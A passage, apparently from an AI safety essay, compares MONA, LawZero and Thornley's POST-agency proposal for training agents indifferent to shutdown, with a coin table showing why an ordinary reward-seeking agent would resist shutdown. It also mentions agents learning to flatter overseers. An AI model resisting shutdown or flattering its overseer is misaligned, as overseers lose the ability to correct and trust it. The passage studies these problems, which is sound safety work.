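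MONA and LawZero both stop training from rewarding certain consequences, but MONA still produces an agent. The agent can learn to flatter its overseer within a single step, and it will probably miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. A calibrated predictor could help the overseer judge which steps are likely to be useful.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different aim, which is to make agents indifferent to when they are shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training them to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent collects coins and can spend one of them on resisting shutdown:

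| | Coins if it stops early | Coins if it stops late | Chance of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 10% |

An ordinary agent that wants coins would resist, because resisting raises its expected total from 5.5 coins to 8.5. Thornley's agent ignores the change in how long it is likely to run and compares only runs of the same length, 4 coins with 5 and 9 with 10. Resisting is worse in both comparisons, so the agent allows the shutdown. To train this behaviour, he and his colleagues reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. The agent then learns to vary the length while still collecting coins efficiently. In their 2024 experiments, this worked with simple agents in small grids.

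The same training is much less certain to work on a language model that has already learned a great deal about shutdown. The approach also works only if resisting shutdown has some disadvantage for the agent, since an agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no other reason not to resist. An agent that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of harm before anyone stops it, like the Hugging Face agents that ended their own runs.
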